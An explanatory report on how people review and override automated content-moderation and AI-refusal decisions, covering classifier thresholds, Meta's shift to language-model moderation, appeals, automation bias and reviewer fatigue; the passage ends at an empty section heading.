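# Human override of automated content moderation, and fatigue among the people who review it

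## How a moderation decision is made and where a person can change it

Content moderation is deciding which posts, images and accounts an online service carries, restricts or removes. On large platforms, software now makes most of these decisions. People decide the cases the software cannot settle and some user complaints, and they also check the software itself. Companies that offer AI models run a similar system on users' requests. The model, or a filter around it, can decide not to carry out a request, which is called a refusal. In both systems, human override means that a person can replace the software's decision with their own. Its value depends on where in the process that person reviews the case and how attentive they still are when it reaches them.

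### From upload to appeal

One Instagram post shows the steps. The pink image had the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese at the top and eight photographs of symptoms below, five of which showed uncovered female nipples. Meta, which owns Instagram, generally bans such nudity but allows it for educational or medical purposes. A classifier trained to find nudity removed the picture anyway, according to *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, a paper by the Oversight Board, an independent body of 21 human rights experts that reviews Meta's decisions.

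A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, usually by way of a score. *PinSieve* (2026), which describes a working system for catching low-quality content, gives the formula. The model produces one number for "yes, this item belongs to the category" and another for "no", and the score is

s = e^yes / (e^no + e^yes)

which always lies between 0 and 1. A "yes" of 2 and a "no" of 0 give about 0.88. The developers also trained the model on written rationales, but the live system passes on only the score, so nobody downstream gets an explanation with it.

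A score has no effect until someone sets a threshold. PinSieve uses one threshold, so items below it pass automatically and items at or above it go to a person. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) analyses a design with two thresholds, in which software decides the cases at both ends of the scale and people decide those in the middle. In its simulations, past some point extra human review adds cost and hardly any accuracy. Meta described a similar split in 2020, telling users that its systems may remove content when they are "near-certain" of a violation and that less certain cases go to review teams. Akshita Singh's *How Meta decides when AI can remove posts* quoted this rule again in August 2026, after Indian officials had complained about automated removals. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes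 a process in which one model predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a second system determines whether to delete it, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a reviewer.

Suppose the two thresholds are 0.30 and 0.95 (all numbers here are invented). If the nudity classifier gives the breast-cancer picture a score of 0.97, the software removes it before anyone has looked at it. This is an automatic label. If the score is 0.80, the software can propose a recommended label, "adult nudity, remove", which a reviewer accepts, changes or rejects before it takes effect. If the reviewer reads the Portuguese heading and lets the picture stay, her decision is an override. If she must choose "medical exception" from a list or type a sentence of her own before closing the case, and a log keeps that entry with the decision, the entry is a recorded reason.

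On the Board's advice, Meta improved how its software picks up context, including text laid over an image, and deployed the change in July 2021. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send human reviewers 2,500 pieces of content that the software would previously have removed. In the two-threshold scheme, those pieces moved from the top band to the middle one. The 2,500 figure does not show how many of them the reviewers then allowed.

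Cases in the middle band wait in a queue. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, each reviewer works through an assigned queue and can pass hard cases to subject experts. Software orders the cases by how severe the harm could be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to be a violation. A user's report does not guarantee a place in the queue, because Meta lets its technology settle a report without a reviewer where it can analyse the content. Software therefore affects human review even where people make the final decision, and a mild mistake that few people see may wait a long time.

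The social network Bluesky publishes its moderation labels as an open data stream, which shows how long such waits can be. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) gathered the labels that the network's default service put on 10.6 million posts in 2025. The median delay was 7.1 seconds for the label "porn" and 8.4 days for "rude". They interpret a long delay as a sign of human involvement, which fits Bluesky's transparency report, though a post can also go unlabelled for a week because nobody reported it.

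After the breast-cancer picture is removed, the person who posted it can appeal. At the Oversight Board's suggestion, Meta now lets people add context the classifier missed, such as why they posted the picture. In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals against removals under its hate speech rules. Eight in ten of the people appealing added context. Of those, one in five said their post was meant to raise awareness, and one in three said it was a joke.

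However, an appeal does not always reach a person. In a case about a video from Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza, Meta's systems removed the post and then rejected the user's appeal based on a classifier score, with no human review at either stage. Such automated review has become more common. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) cites *Financial Times* reporting that by June 2026 large language models had taken over about half of Meta's review requests from people, and that Meta was aiming for 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) found that the only way to contest a wrongful ban is often through more AI. Under the policy stated in Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), however, people keep the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. *Meta's Content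 Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told the *Guardian* in November that wrong removals had become harder to fix. Meta rejected that description of its system.

Human review of an appeal is not fully independent, because the reviewer works with the same policy, training and tools as the system that made the first decision. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) makes this point by treating a reversal as the platform admitting its own error, not as outside proof of the right answer.

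### The same steps when an AI model refuses

A security engineer might ask Claude Opus 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to run a penetration test, which is an authorised attack on her employer's network to find its weak points. Anthropic runs safety classifiers on every request. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes these as smaller AI systems that detect when a user asks for a restricted task or when the model produces harmful output. They check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document the engineer attached can trigger a classifier even if her message would not.

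According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, if the cybersecurity classifier flags the engineer's request, the system by default reruns it on Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and notifies her of the switch. Requests that try to extract the model's internal reasoning are blocked without a fallback. In the terms used for the Instagram picture, her request is automatically labeled, and the effect is closer to demotion than to deletion.

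She can edit the message and retry, or go back to Opus 5, where the same classifier may be triggered again if the original request is still in the conversation. She can also send feedback or, since her purpose is defensive, apply to a verification programme that gives approved organisations access with fewer cyber restrictions. No employee reads her blocked request and decides whether to release it. Staff make decisions when they tune the classifier and approve applicants, and these decisions affect whole classes of requests and users. Other refusals come from the way the developer trained the model, not from a separate filter, so there is no threshold to adjust.

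### Who can override

The author of a post, or the person who makes a request to a model, usually has the least power over a moderation decision, but they can contest it, supply context or change their own text. Meta's software warns people who are about to publish a likely violation and gives them a chance to edit the post. Over 12 weeks in 2023, more than 100 million pieces of content triggered these warnings. An author who rewrites the post avoids the penalty, but the classification of the original wording stands. Unlike authors, readers on Bluesky can change what a label does in their own feeds, where its default action may be to hide the post, show a warning or just display a badge.

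A reviewer can reverse a decision, but only in the case they are reviewing. Reviewers on Facebook and Instagram are paid staff or contractors, while volunteers do much of the work on Reddit.

Administrators control the settings that produce the decisions. Early in the Israel–Gaza war of 2023, Meta temporarily lowered the confidence thresholds of several classifiers for content from the region, and its software began removing posts that were only slightly likely to break the rules. Reviewers could not reverse that change by restoring posts. A similar problem arose when a human reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to what Meta calls a Media Matching Service bank, a store of images that the company's systems recognise and act on wherever they reappear. According to the Oversight Board, 215 users appealed and 98% of them won, but these appeals corrected only individual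 removals, and the cartoon stayed in the bank until the case reached the Board.

The Board is one outside appeal body, and courts can act as another, though legal duties of review vary from place to place. In October 2026 Brazil's electoral court ordered Meta to treat both presidential candidates equally, under threat of a daily fine. Wallace reports that Meta's filing to the court then listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts. Outside bodies take few cases and take them late, but unlike a reviewer's override, their rulings can change how the platform handles later cases.

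### Two kinds of error and two directions of override

A false positive is a harmless item that the software classifies as a violation, like the breast-cancer picture. A false negative is a violation that it lets through. The Oversight Board's example is a Facebook post in Polish that encouraged transgender people to kill themselves, using a coded phrase and an image of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag. Meta's automated systems did not detect this meaning, and the Board overturned the company's decision to leave the post up.

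For a given classifier, moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. A lower threshold for removal catches more violations but also removes more harmless posts, as happened with the wartime settings. PinSieve's developers chose their threshold to keep false negatives under a set limit. Anthropic made a similar choice for Fable 5, another of its models. In its *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, Anthropic describes the safeguards as "deliberately conservative" and acknowledges that harmless technical work sometimes triggers them.

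Singh and colleagues measured both false positives and missed content on Bluesky, judging the posts themselves. They agreed with the label on 83.7% of 1,000 labelled posts, so they would count 163 as false positives. In 1,000 posts drawn at random, they found 4.5 times as much harmful content as the service had labelled, so it caught roughly 22%. Other judges might draw the line elsewhere, particularly for a label like "rude", but on this evidence the service misses far more posts than it wrongly labels.

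An override that allows something corrects a false positive, as when a reviewer restores a removed picture or someone releases a request that a filter blocked. An override that restricts something corrects a false negative, as when a person takes down a post that software had passed or halts a task that an AI model was about to perform. People get far more help in finding false positives, because the author of a removed post knows about the removal and has a motive to complain. False negatives reach a reviewer only if another user reports them or the platform checks a sample of what its software let through, as PinSieve's operators do.

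Fatigue can weaken both kinds of override. Agreeing with the software usually takes one click. To disagree, the reviewer has to read the caption, perhaps translate it, look up the exception in the policy, possibly write down a reason, and accept responsibility for any mistake. As hours and cases mount, she is more drawn to the option that takes the least effort. That is generally the default, meaning whatever will happen if she does nothing or simply confirms. The default for the breast-cancer picture was removal, so a tired reviewer leaves a false positive in place. The default for the Polish post was to leave it up, so the same tiredness leaves a false negative. Whether exhaustion makes reviewers harsher or more lenient therefore depends on what the system does without them.

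Automation bias, the tendency to accept what software suggests even when other evidence contradicts it, can produce the same outcome in someone who is fully rested. A reviewer with this bias might read the words "Breast Cancer", see "adult nudity, remove" beside them, and conclude that the software must have detected something she had missed. There is little reason to think that a break, which would help a tired reviewer, would also help her.

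### What automation leaves for people to do

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described the underlying problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where designers automate what they can and leave operators "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". Operators must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and both jobs are harder than they look. Drawing on laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and automation has removed the routine work that used to provide it.

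Moderation requires people both to decide difficult cases and to monitor the software. Software handles obvious nudity and obvious holiday photographs, and reviewers decide what is left, such as medical images, jokes and slurs that people use about themselves. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* describes a shift in human effort from deciding cases to measuring quality by sampling the software's decisions. Bainbridge's half-hour limit probably applies better to this sampling, where errors are rare, than to a queue of disputed posts that each need a judgement. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable, but it relied on published cases and could not establish how widespread they were.

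She also asked how a person can correct a computer that was installed because it decides better than people do, a problem that has become more pressing as classifiers improve. Meta reports that in its own tests, its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers. Even if that figure is right, changing decisions at random would make the results worse, but reviewers who are less accurate on average can still improve them if they can tell which decisions to change, for instance because they know the slang or have read the whole thread.

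There is little direct evidence on how well moderators override automated decisions, because platforms rarely let outsiders inspect the logs of what reviewers saw and decided. Few studies follow the same reviewers over time, which would be necessary to distinguish the effects of fatigue from those of harder cases.

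## Automatic labels: decisions that take effect before anyone looks

A platform that lets software act without human review can moderate content faster, but it accepts that some removals will be wrong. The number of wrong removals depends largely on where the platform sets the two thresholds introduced above, since people review only the content that falls between them.

### What the thresholds do to errors and workload

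Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts, of which 10,000 break its rules (all numbers here are invented), and automatically removes every post its classifier flags. With a loose threshold, it would remove 8,000 violations and miss 2,000, but it would also remove 4,950 harmless posts. With a strict threshold, it would remove only 495 harmless posts, a tenth as many, but it would miss 5,000 violations.

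The platform can also use both thresholds. The software then removes the 5,495 posts above the strict threshold without human review. People review the 12,950 − 5,495 = 7,455 posts between the two thresholds, of which 3,000 (40%) break the rules. The other 987,050 posts stay up unread, and 2,000 of them break the rules. Reviewers therefore read fewer than 1% of all posts. If they made no mistakes, the platform would remove 8,000 violations and 495 harmless posts.

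| Setting | Software removes (wrongly) | People review (share that break the rules) | Violations left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both thresholds as above | 5,495 (495) | 7,455 (40%) | 2,000 |
| Upper threshold raised | 4,099 (99) | 8,851 (45%) | 2,000 |
| Upper threshold lowered to meet the lower | 12,950 (4,950) | 0 | 2,000 |
| Lower threshold lowered | 5,495 (495) | 23,305 (17%) | 1,000 |
| Lower threshold raised to meet the upper | 5,495 (495) | 0 | 5,000 |

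Raising the upper threshold reduces wrong removals but gives reviewers more work. In the second row, the software acts alone on only 4,000 violations and 99 harmless posts. Reviewers receive 1,396 more cases than in the first row, and the platform avoids 396 wrong removals, which is about three and a half extra reviews for each wrong removal avoided. In the third row, the queue is empty, and there are ten times as many wrong removals as in the first row.

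Moving the lower threshold trades missed violations against reviewers' time. In the fourth row, the classifier flags 9,000 violations and 19,800 harmless posts. Reviewers read 15,850 more posts to find 1,000 more violations, or about 16 posts for each one, and most of their queue is now harmless. The number of wrong removals stays at 495, because those posts never enter the queue. The table's figures also depend on reviewers judging the last post as accurately as the first, which is doubtful because people tire.

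The same threshold also produces a larger share of mistaken removals for rarer kinds of violation. At the strict threshold, the classifier wrongly flags only one harmless post in 2,000, but 9% of the automatic removals are mistakes because harmless posts are so numerous. If only 1,000 of the million posts broke the rules and the classifier kept the same rates, it would remove 500 violations and about 500 harmless posts, so about half of its removals would be mistakes.

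### Letting people choose where the model may act alone

A threshold also relies on the model's confidence score, which can be high even when the model is wrong, especially on material unlike its training data. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on Wikipedia comments and ran it on Reddit comments. Even at a threshold of 0.93, only 58% of the comments it flagged were toxic. When they tried a version of the model on a live Reddit forum, the moderators asked them to shut it down because it raised so many false alarms.

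They proposed a different way to limit the software, which they call conditional delegation. Before the model goes live, people look at how it behaves on different kinds of content and mark out the regions where they trust it. In their version, a region is a keyword. The software acts on a comment only if the comment contains the keyword and the model also predicts that it is toxic. A platform could send everything else to reviewers or to another model. The measure of a good rule is its precision, the share of flagged comments that really are toxic. For a keyword r,

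precision(r) = (toxic comments that contain r and that the model flags) / (all comments that contain r and that the model flags)

The word "you" was among the most productive delegation rules that participants found for the Wikipedia comments, because the model was good at telling a personal attack from a plain form of address. An ordinary keyword filter makes no such distinction, so one that reported every comment containing "you" would be useless.

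Lai and colleagues tested the idea with 240 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and kept the 234 who passed a check on recognising toxic comments. Half worked on Wikipedia comments like those the model was trained on, and half on Reddit comments. Each participant used one of four versions of a tool for searching the comments by keyword. The first gave no information about the model, so its users wrote plain filters like those Reddit's volunteer moderators already set up. The second added the model's prediction for each comment. The third also highlighted the words behind each prediction, and the fourth added a list of the 15 words the model relied on most often. Participants had to submit at least ten rules. They earned ten cents for every 100 toxic comments their rules caught and lost ten cents for every 100 harmless ones.

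The delegation rules made the model more precise on both sets of comments. On the Wikipedia comments, the model alone beat the plain filters, and the model combined with the rules did better still. On Reddit, where the model was much weaker, the combination did not beat the filters. When Lai and colleagues scored each person's rules as a set, participants who saw the list of frequent words did worse there than those with no model. The list probably steered them towards common swear words, which Reddit users often write without hostility.

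The classifier used BERT, which is much smaller than current language models, and a newer model might handle Reddit's slang better. The participants were not experienced moderators, and the study mainly measured how often the software was right when it acted, with little measurement of the toxic comments that the rules didn't cover. The more general argument for the method is that a person who has checked the model on a particular kind of content has evidence that a confidence score does not provide. People also do this checking before there is a review queue to tire them. But one careless rule affects every comment that matches it, much as one reviewer's mistake with the Colombian cartoon led Meta's software to remove it repeatedly.

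### Meta's move to language models

In the invented example, people decide everything in the middle band. Meta has been giving more of that work to large language models, the technology behind chatbots, so decisions that used to wait for a reviewer are becoming automatic labels. In late May 2025, the American public radio station WYSU (2025) quoted a company report in which Meta claimed that such models were beginning to operate "beyond that of human performance for select policy areas".

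Meta (2026) announced on 19 March that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) added that the new tools run on large language models and that Accenture was one of the firms that had supplied human moderators. Under the plan, software will take over repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics, while people will continue to make the highest-stakes decisions.

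Meta's announcement said that in early tests the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams while making over 60% fewer mistakes, and found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught before. Violations of these kinds often follow a recognisable pattern, so the results are weaker evidence of how well the systems handle satire, or slurs that people quote in order to condemn them.

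The best-known figures came later, in the *Financial Times* story of June 2026. Accounts of the story differ on when language models began handling half of Meta's review requests. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* places it in 2025, whereas Social Media Today (2026) treats 50% as the current share, so June 2026 is the safer date. Meta told the newspaper that its models had made 13% fewer errors than people in tests since March and had caught 10% more actual violations. The newspaper also reported expected savings of billions of dollars, but Meta denied that cost was the reason for the change.

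One Meta insider said that the models still removed harmless posts or shadow-banned them (hid them from other users), and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. Staff also complained that the company lacked adequate measures of how well the models performed, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta rejected this. The same article reports that the models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. If so, Meta will have fewer new human decisions to train on as it replaces reviewers, and the models may keep repeating any mistakes those reviewers made.

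Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) relays the account of the employees who complained anonymously to the *Guardian* in November about wrong removals. They said that Meta had cut some moderation teams to a half or a third of their former size. They also said that the systems often misread context, especially in languages other than English, and that each failure now reached more users because software works much faster than people. A Meta spokesperson responded with the same two figures, 13% and 10%.

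These accounts are hard to weigh against each other. Employees see mistakes that outsiders cannot, but a few anonymous witnesses are not enough to show how common those mistakes are, and some may fear for their jobs. Meta has data that could settle the matter but has published very little of it.

### What Meta's comparison leaves out

Meta says that before a model makes real decisions, it compares the model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. It says it moves to what it calls "AI-first enforcement" only once the technology has consistently done better than existing systems in all its tests. But Infobae points out that the public does not know how Meta ran the tests behind the 13% figure, what it counted as an error or which languages it included, and that nobody independent has checked the result.

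The reviewers' own error rate is also missing. With 13% fewer mistakes, the models would be wrong in 8.7% of cases if reviewers were wrong in 10%, and in about 26% if reviewers were wrong in 30%. It is unclear whether the reviewers in the test had the time and information needed for a careful decision. A model can outperform a reviewer who has a few seconds per post much more easily than one who can read the whole thread.

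A model can also lower the average error rate while making more mistakes for one group of users. Suppose 90% of the test posts are in English and 10% are in Amharic, and human reviewers are wrong on 10% of each. If the model is wrong on 8% of the English posts and 15% of the Amharic ones, its overall error rate is 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 15% = 8.7%. It makes 13% fewer mistakes than the reviewers overall, but 50% more on Amharic posts. The Oversight Board has said that companies should not judge models by combined tests in which English has too large a share. Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from around 80 languages, so the results for each language would matter a great deal.

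The model in use may also have changed. Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation, and according to The Decoder it recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Neither The Decoder nor heise online identifies the model that achieved the 13%.

### How an automatic error comes to light

Even if the figures are right, they compare the software's mistakes with people's mistakes at the moment of decision, and don't measure how many are later corrected. A reviewer has a chance to stop an error in a recommended label before it does harm, but an error in an automatic label stands unless the affected user appeals or the platform happens to pick that decision for an audit (a check of a sample of past decisions).

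In the worked example, the software wrongly removes 495 posts. If one author in five appeals and a careful person reads every appeal, the platform restores 99 posts and 396 stay down. Authors can only appeal decisions they know about, and a shadow-banned user may never notice that fewer people see their posts. If a language model also decides the appeal, it may well misread the post the same way again unless the author supplies something new.

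Some users who appeal hear nothing. Repro Uncensored, an organisation that monitors digital censorship, recorded 657 incidents in the first half of 2026. In 296 cases someone reported having appealed, but the group has a documented response in only 98, and it does not know whether a person wrote those responses. Meta's platforms accounted for 514 of the incidents, compared with 210 in all of 2025, though the count may have risen partly because more people had heard of the group. Infobae cautions that these are only the incidents one group could document, and that they do not prove that each decision was wrong or that AI caused it. In June 2026 the Oversight Board recommended clearer explanations for disabled accounts and more effective appeals, with human review in difficult cases.

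Uncorrected mistakes also add up. Meta's penalties depend partly on an account's record of violations, and the Oversight Board has warned that automation can add violations quickly enough to get an account disabled. A user who doesn't appeal two wrong removals because the posts were trivial may have them counted against her after a third.

An audit does not depend on complaints, but it corrects few cases directly. If the platform in the example checks 1% of its automatic removals, it looks at 55 posts and can expect to find about five mistakes. The audit is more useful for estimating the error rate, since the estimate can lead administrators to raise the threshold and so prevent later mistakes. But with five errors in 55 posts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 20%, and a sample that small might contain no posts in a less common language. Meta states that it continuously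 evaluates every model after deployment, but does not say how many decisions it samples or how often it finds them wrong.

Audits work least well on the posts that the software leaves alone. In the example, only about one in 500 of these posts breaks the rules, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about two violations. The remaining way to find violations is through reports from other users, but these do not always reach a person. In March 2020 Facebook, short of moderators, warned that nobody would review some of the content users reported. Axios' *Facebook's content-review black hole* (2023) found that three years later the company was still not fully reviewing everything users flagged.

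## Recommended labels: how a suggestion changes the reviewer's judgement

Recommended labels should lead to fewer wrong removals than automatic ones, but only if reviewers are willing to disagree with the software when it is wrong. Seeing the suggested label first may change how a reviewer judges the post.

### What the reviewer sees

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) shows two versions of a review screen from an experiment with moderators at Snapchat. At the top of both, moderators read that the post has been reported and is potentially harmful, and are asked whether it violates the platform's policy. Below are the post and two answers, "violation" and "no violation". One version adds the text of the rule that the post supposedly breaks. The other colours the relevant words and explains the colours. In a post calling a group of people demons, for example,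 one colour marks the group and another marks the dehumanising comparison. Either answer takes one click, but the rest of the screen suggests that the post is a violation.

Other tools preselect the proposed label, so agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes several. The timing of the suggestion also matters. A tool can show its label with the post, after the reviewer's first verdict, or only on request. In most of the experiments below, people saw the suggestion while they were still deciding.

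### How far suggestions move people's answers

For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara hired 410 people through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, to label excerpts from recorded community conversations. The main experiment used 200 excerpts about health and vaccines in New York and 20 possible labels, such as "Basing decisions on data". Five people read each excerpt. One group worked without help, and the others saw labels proposed by OpenAI's language model GPT-4, either in a plain list, in a list marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted in the answer form.

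A majority of the five annotators chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 would have proposed when they worked without suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they saw them. Highlighting increased unanimity the most, with all five annotators choosing 38% of the highlighted labels, compared with 8% when they worked unaided. The label "Basing decisions on data" went from 4 excerpts to 19 when GPT-4's labels appeared as a plain list. The annotators passed comprehension checks about as often with suggestions as without, so they were probably still reading. They took longer with suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 unaided, although an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were may explain part of the increase.

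Many of these excerpts have no single right answer, so the experiment shows that suggestions changed people's answers, but not that they made them worse. The suggestions also raised GPT-4's score when Schroeder and colleagues compared its labels with the human ones. Its F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model adds wrong labels or misses right ones, was 0.47 against people who had worked alone and 0.79 against people who had seen its suggestions. A platform will therefore overestimate its classifier's performance if it tests the classifier against labels that reviewers accepted from that classifier.

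Researchers need tasks with known answers to find out whether people follow wrong advice. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 adults in Germany to report illegal posts on a simulated social network. Each person saw ten harmless posts and two illegal ones, and had to choose the provision of German law that an illegal post broke. One group had no help, another saw a single provision highlighted with a short rationale, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected. In both assisted groups, the software was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. The participants were ordinary users, but matching posts to rules is also a large part of a moderator's job.

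Two experiments outside moderation measured how often people accept advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of trials, and some participants saw its advice in a richer interface than others did. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people were given only the 122 test items on which a model had low confidence, much as a platform with two thresholds sends reviewers the items that score between them. The model was right on 46 of the 122.

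| Experiment and form of advice | When the advice was right | When the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sekwenz and colleagues, one highlighted suggestion | 86.7% answered correctly | 46.0% answered correctly |
| Sekwenz and colleagues, arguments for and against several options | 82.0% answered correctly | 74.0% answered correctly |
| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, simplest interface | 67.8% followed it | 56.2% followed it |
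| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, richest interface | 77.4% followed it | 64.6% followed it |
| *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* | 77.0% followed it | 61.0% followed it |

In the reporting experiment, compared with the balanced arguments, the single suggestion reduced correct reports much more when it was wrong than it increased them when it was right. Based on these figures, it would produce more correct reports overall only if the software were right at least 86% of the time. The true threshold may be higher, since the 4.7-point advantage with correct advice could be due to chance.

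In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the richer interface made people follow the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, and they became no better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. Across all versions of the interface, participants rejected the advice in 30.5% of trials, and the advice was correct in about two-thirds of those cases. Accepting all of the advice would have made them right 75% of the time, but they could have been right at most 67% of the time with the richest interface and 62% with the simplest.

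People who accept a wrong suggestion might also have been wrong without it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports that people who rejected a wrong suggestion gave the right answer only 28.9% of the time. Items that software gets wrong can be hard for people too, so a reviewer who correctly doubts a suggestion may not know the right answer.

Following a suggestion can make decisions fairer. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) had 50 people judge real disputes between merchants and customers on Dianping, a Chinese review platform. People judging alone tended to favour the merchant in several situations, for example when the merchant offered compensation. Suggestions labelled as AI advice reduced most of these biases but increased a few. The researchers had written the suggestions beforehand, based on real moderators' judgements, so the study tested good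 advice with an AI label rather than a real model's output. A model with the same biases as the participants might have had the opposite effect.

The Snapchat experiment is the most direct evidence on professionals, and it is more reassuring. Each of the 25 moderators judged 2,400 posts, a third with no explanation, a third with the rule and a third with coloured words. Calabrese and colleagues deliberately included errors. In each third, 10% of the posts broke no rule, and another 10% broke a rule but any explanation shown with them was wrong. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed the moderators' accuracy, even on these posts. Each moderator saw about 80 harmless posts in each version, so a large effect would probably have been visible. But accuracy was judged against answers from crowd workers, who may know the rules less well than the moderators, and the moderators knew that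 the researchers were timing them.

### Flags on Wikipedia

Some evidence comes from Wikipedia volunteers doing their usual work. They can revert (undo) one another's edits, and a model called ORES helps by scoring each edit from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to damage the article. If the score passes a threshold, a tool called RCFilters puts a coloured dot beside the edit in the list of recent changes: yellow for "maybe damaging", orange for "likely damaging" and red for "very likely damaging". The volunteers decide what to do about the edit.

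In *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (2020), TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker examined 23 language editions of Wikipedia between January 2019 and March 2020. They used a regression discontinuity design, comparing edits that scored just below a threshold with edits that scored just above it, at most 0.03 away. The model rates the two groups as nearly the same in quality, but only edits above the threshold are flagged, so a sudden jump in reverts at that point is probably due to the flag.

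On English Wikipedia, a "likely damaging" flag raised the chance that an edit was reverted from about 25% to about 47%, and a "maybe damaging" flag raised it from just under 6% to about 17%. The red flag raised it less, from about 73% to 80%, and that estimate is less reliable because bots on some editions automatically revert edits that pass the same threshold.

The flags also changed whose edits the volunteers reverted. Just below the "likely damaging" threshold, they reverted 33.5% of edits by people without an account but only 15.5% of edits by registered users, even though the model scored both groups similarly. Just above it, the rates were 50.2% and 44.5%. The volunteers seem to have given registered users the benefit of the doubt when there was no flag, and the flag removed most of that advantage.

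A second comparison gave the opposite result. Some registered users have no profile page, which often means they are new. A "maybe damaging" flag raised the revert rate for these users from 5.6% to 18.1%, but only from 4% to 7.4% for users with a page. TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest that volunteers were not especially suspicious of people without profile pages already, so the flag had little unfairness to correct. The model is also somewhat biased against this group, which may have widened the gap.

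The study estimated how many reverts were mistaken by measuring the share that a third editor undid. For edits by people without an account, this share fell slightly at the "likely damaging" threshold, from 3.08% to 2.81%, so there is no sign that the extra reverts were more often wrong. But third editors probably miss many bad reverts, particularly on pages that few people watch.

The jump from 25% to 47% likely overstates how much a flag changes a reviewer's opinion, because volunteers can filter the list to show only flagged edits, and an edit just below the threshold may go unopened. In a moderation queue, the reviewer has to decide every case she receives, so a label has less influence on which posts she reads.

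### Why hotline workers often resisted wrong scores

Social workers on the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were better at noticing wrong scores. They decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, software has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most cases. If the software predicts a high enough risk that a child will be removed from home, it also shows a "mandatory" label, and the workers then need a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

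The county later discovered that a fault had fed the model wrong inputs, often zeros in place of a family's actual history. Using data on 11,802 reports, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and examined what staff did when the displayed score was wrong. It would have been unethical to show staff wrong scores deliberately for an experiment.

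Staff used the tool but also relied on their own judgement. They investigated 71% of the cases that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58% of comparable cases before the software arrived. They investigated 66% of all cases that displayed the label and 57% of those that displayed it by mistake. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. These choices were often good. Among the cases they investigated in this range, more than half of those whose score should have been higher led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

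The workers were less successful with scores that were too high, which they clearly discounted only at the top of the scale. They also investigated most of the cases that were wrongly given a mandatory label. Some of those families may well have needed a visit, because the fault usually changed a score only slightly and the recalculated score is also a prediction.

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why the workers judged independently, but they suggest that access to other information mattered most. Staff heard the call and could look up the family's records, which often contained the correct history even when the model had received a zero. Many moderators have less information. If the screen shows only the picture and caption that the classifier has already processed, the reviewer has no basis for disagreeing except their own interpretation of the same material.

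The type of error probably mattered too. A zero is easy to spot as wrong when the file shows several past investigations. In the German reporting experiment, people did worst when the software proposed a provision close to the right one, and were much better at rejecting one unrelated to the post. When a classifier labels a quoted slur as an attack, the error is harder to catch because the label looks plausible.

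Expertise helps, but apparently not enough by itself. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and crowd workers made teaching decisions with an AI's help. When the AI showed a wrong label without an explanation, the tutors' answers were wrong 66.0% of the time and the crowd workers' 75.5%. The Allegheny staff had also learned the job before the software arrived, so they had practice deciding without it. It is unclear whether people hired later would do as well, and the same concern applies to new moderators who have only ever worked with suggested labels.

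Hotline staff had time to check the records, whereas the Snapchat moderators took about 18 seconds per post on average. But more time helps only if reviewers have something to check. Participants in the German experiment typically spent more than three minutes on a report, and over half of those shown a single highlighted suggestion still chose a wrong provision when the software was wrong.

### Suggestions to the author before posting

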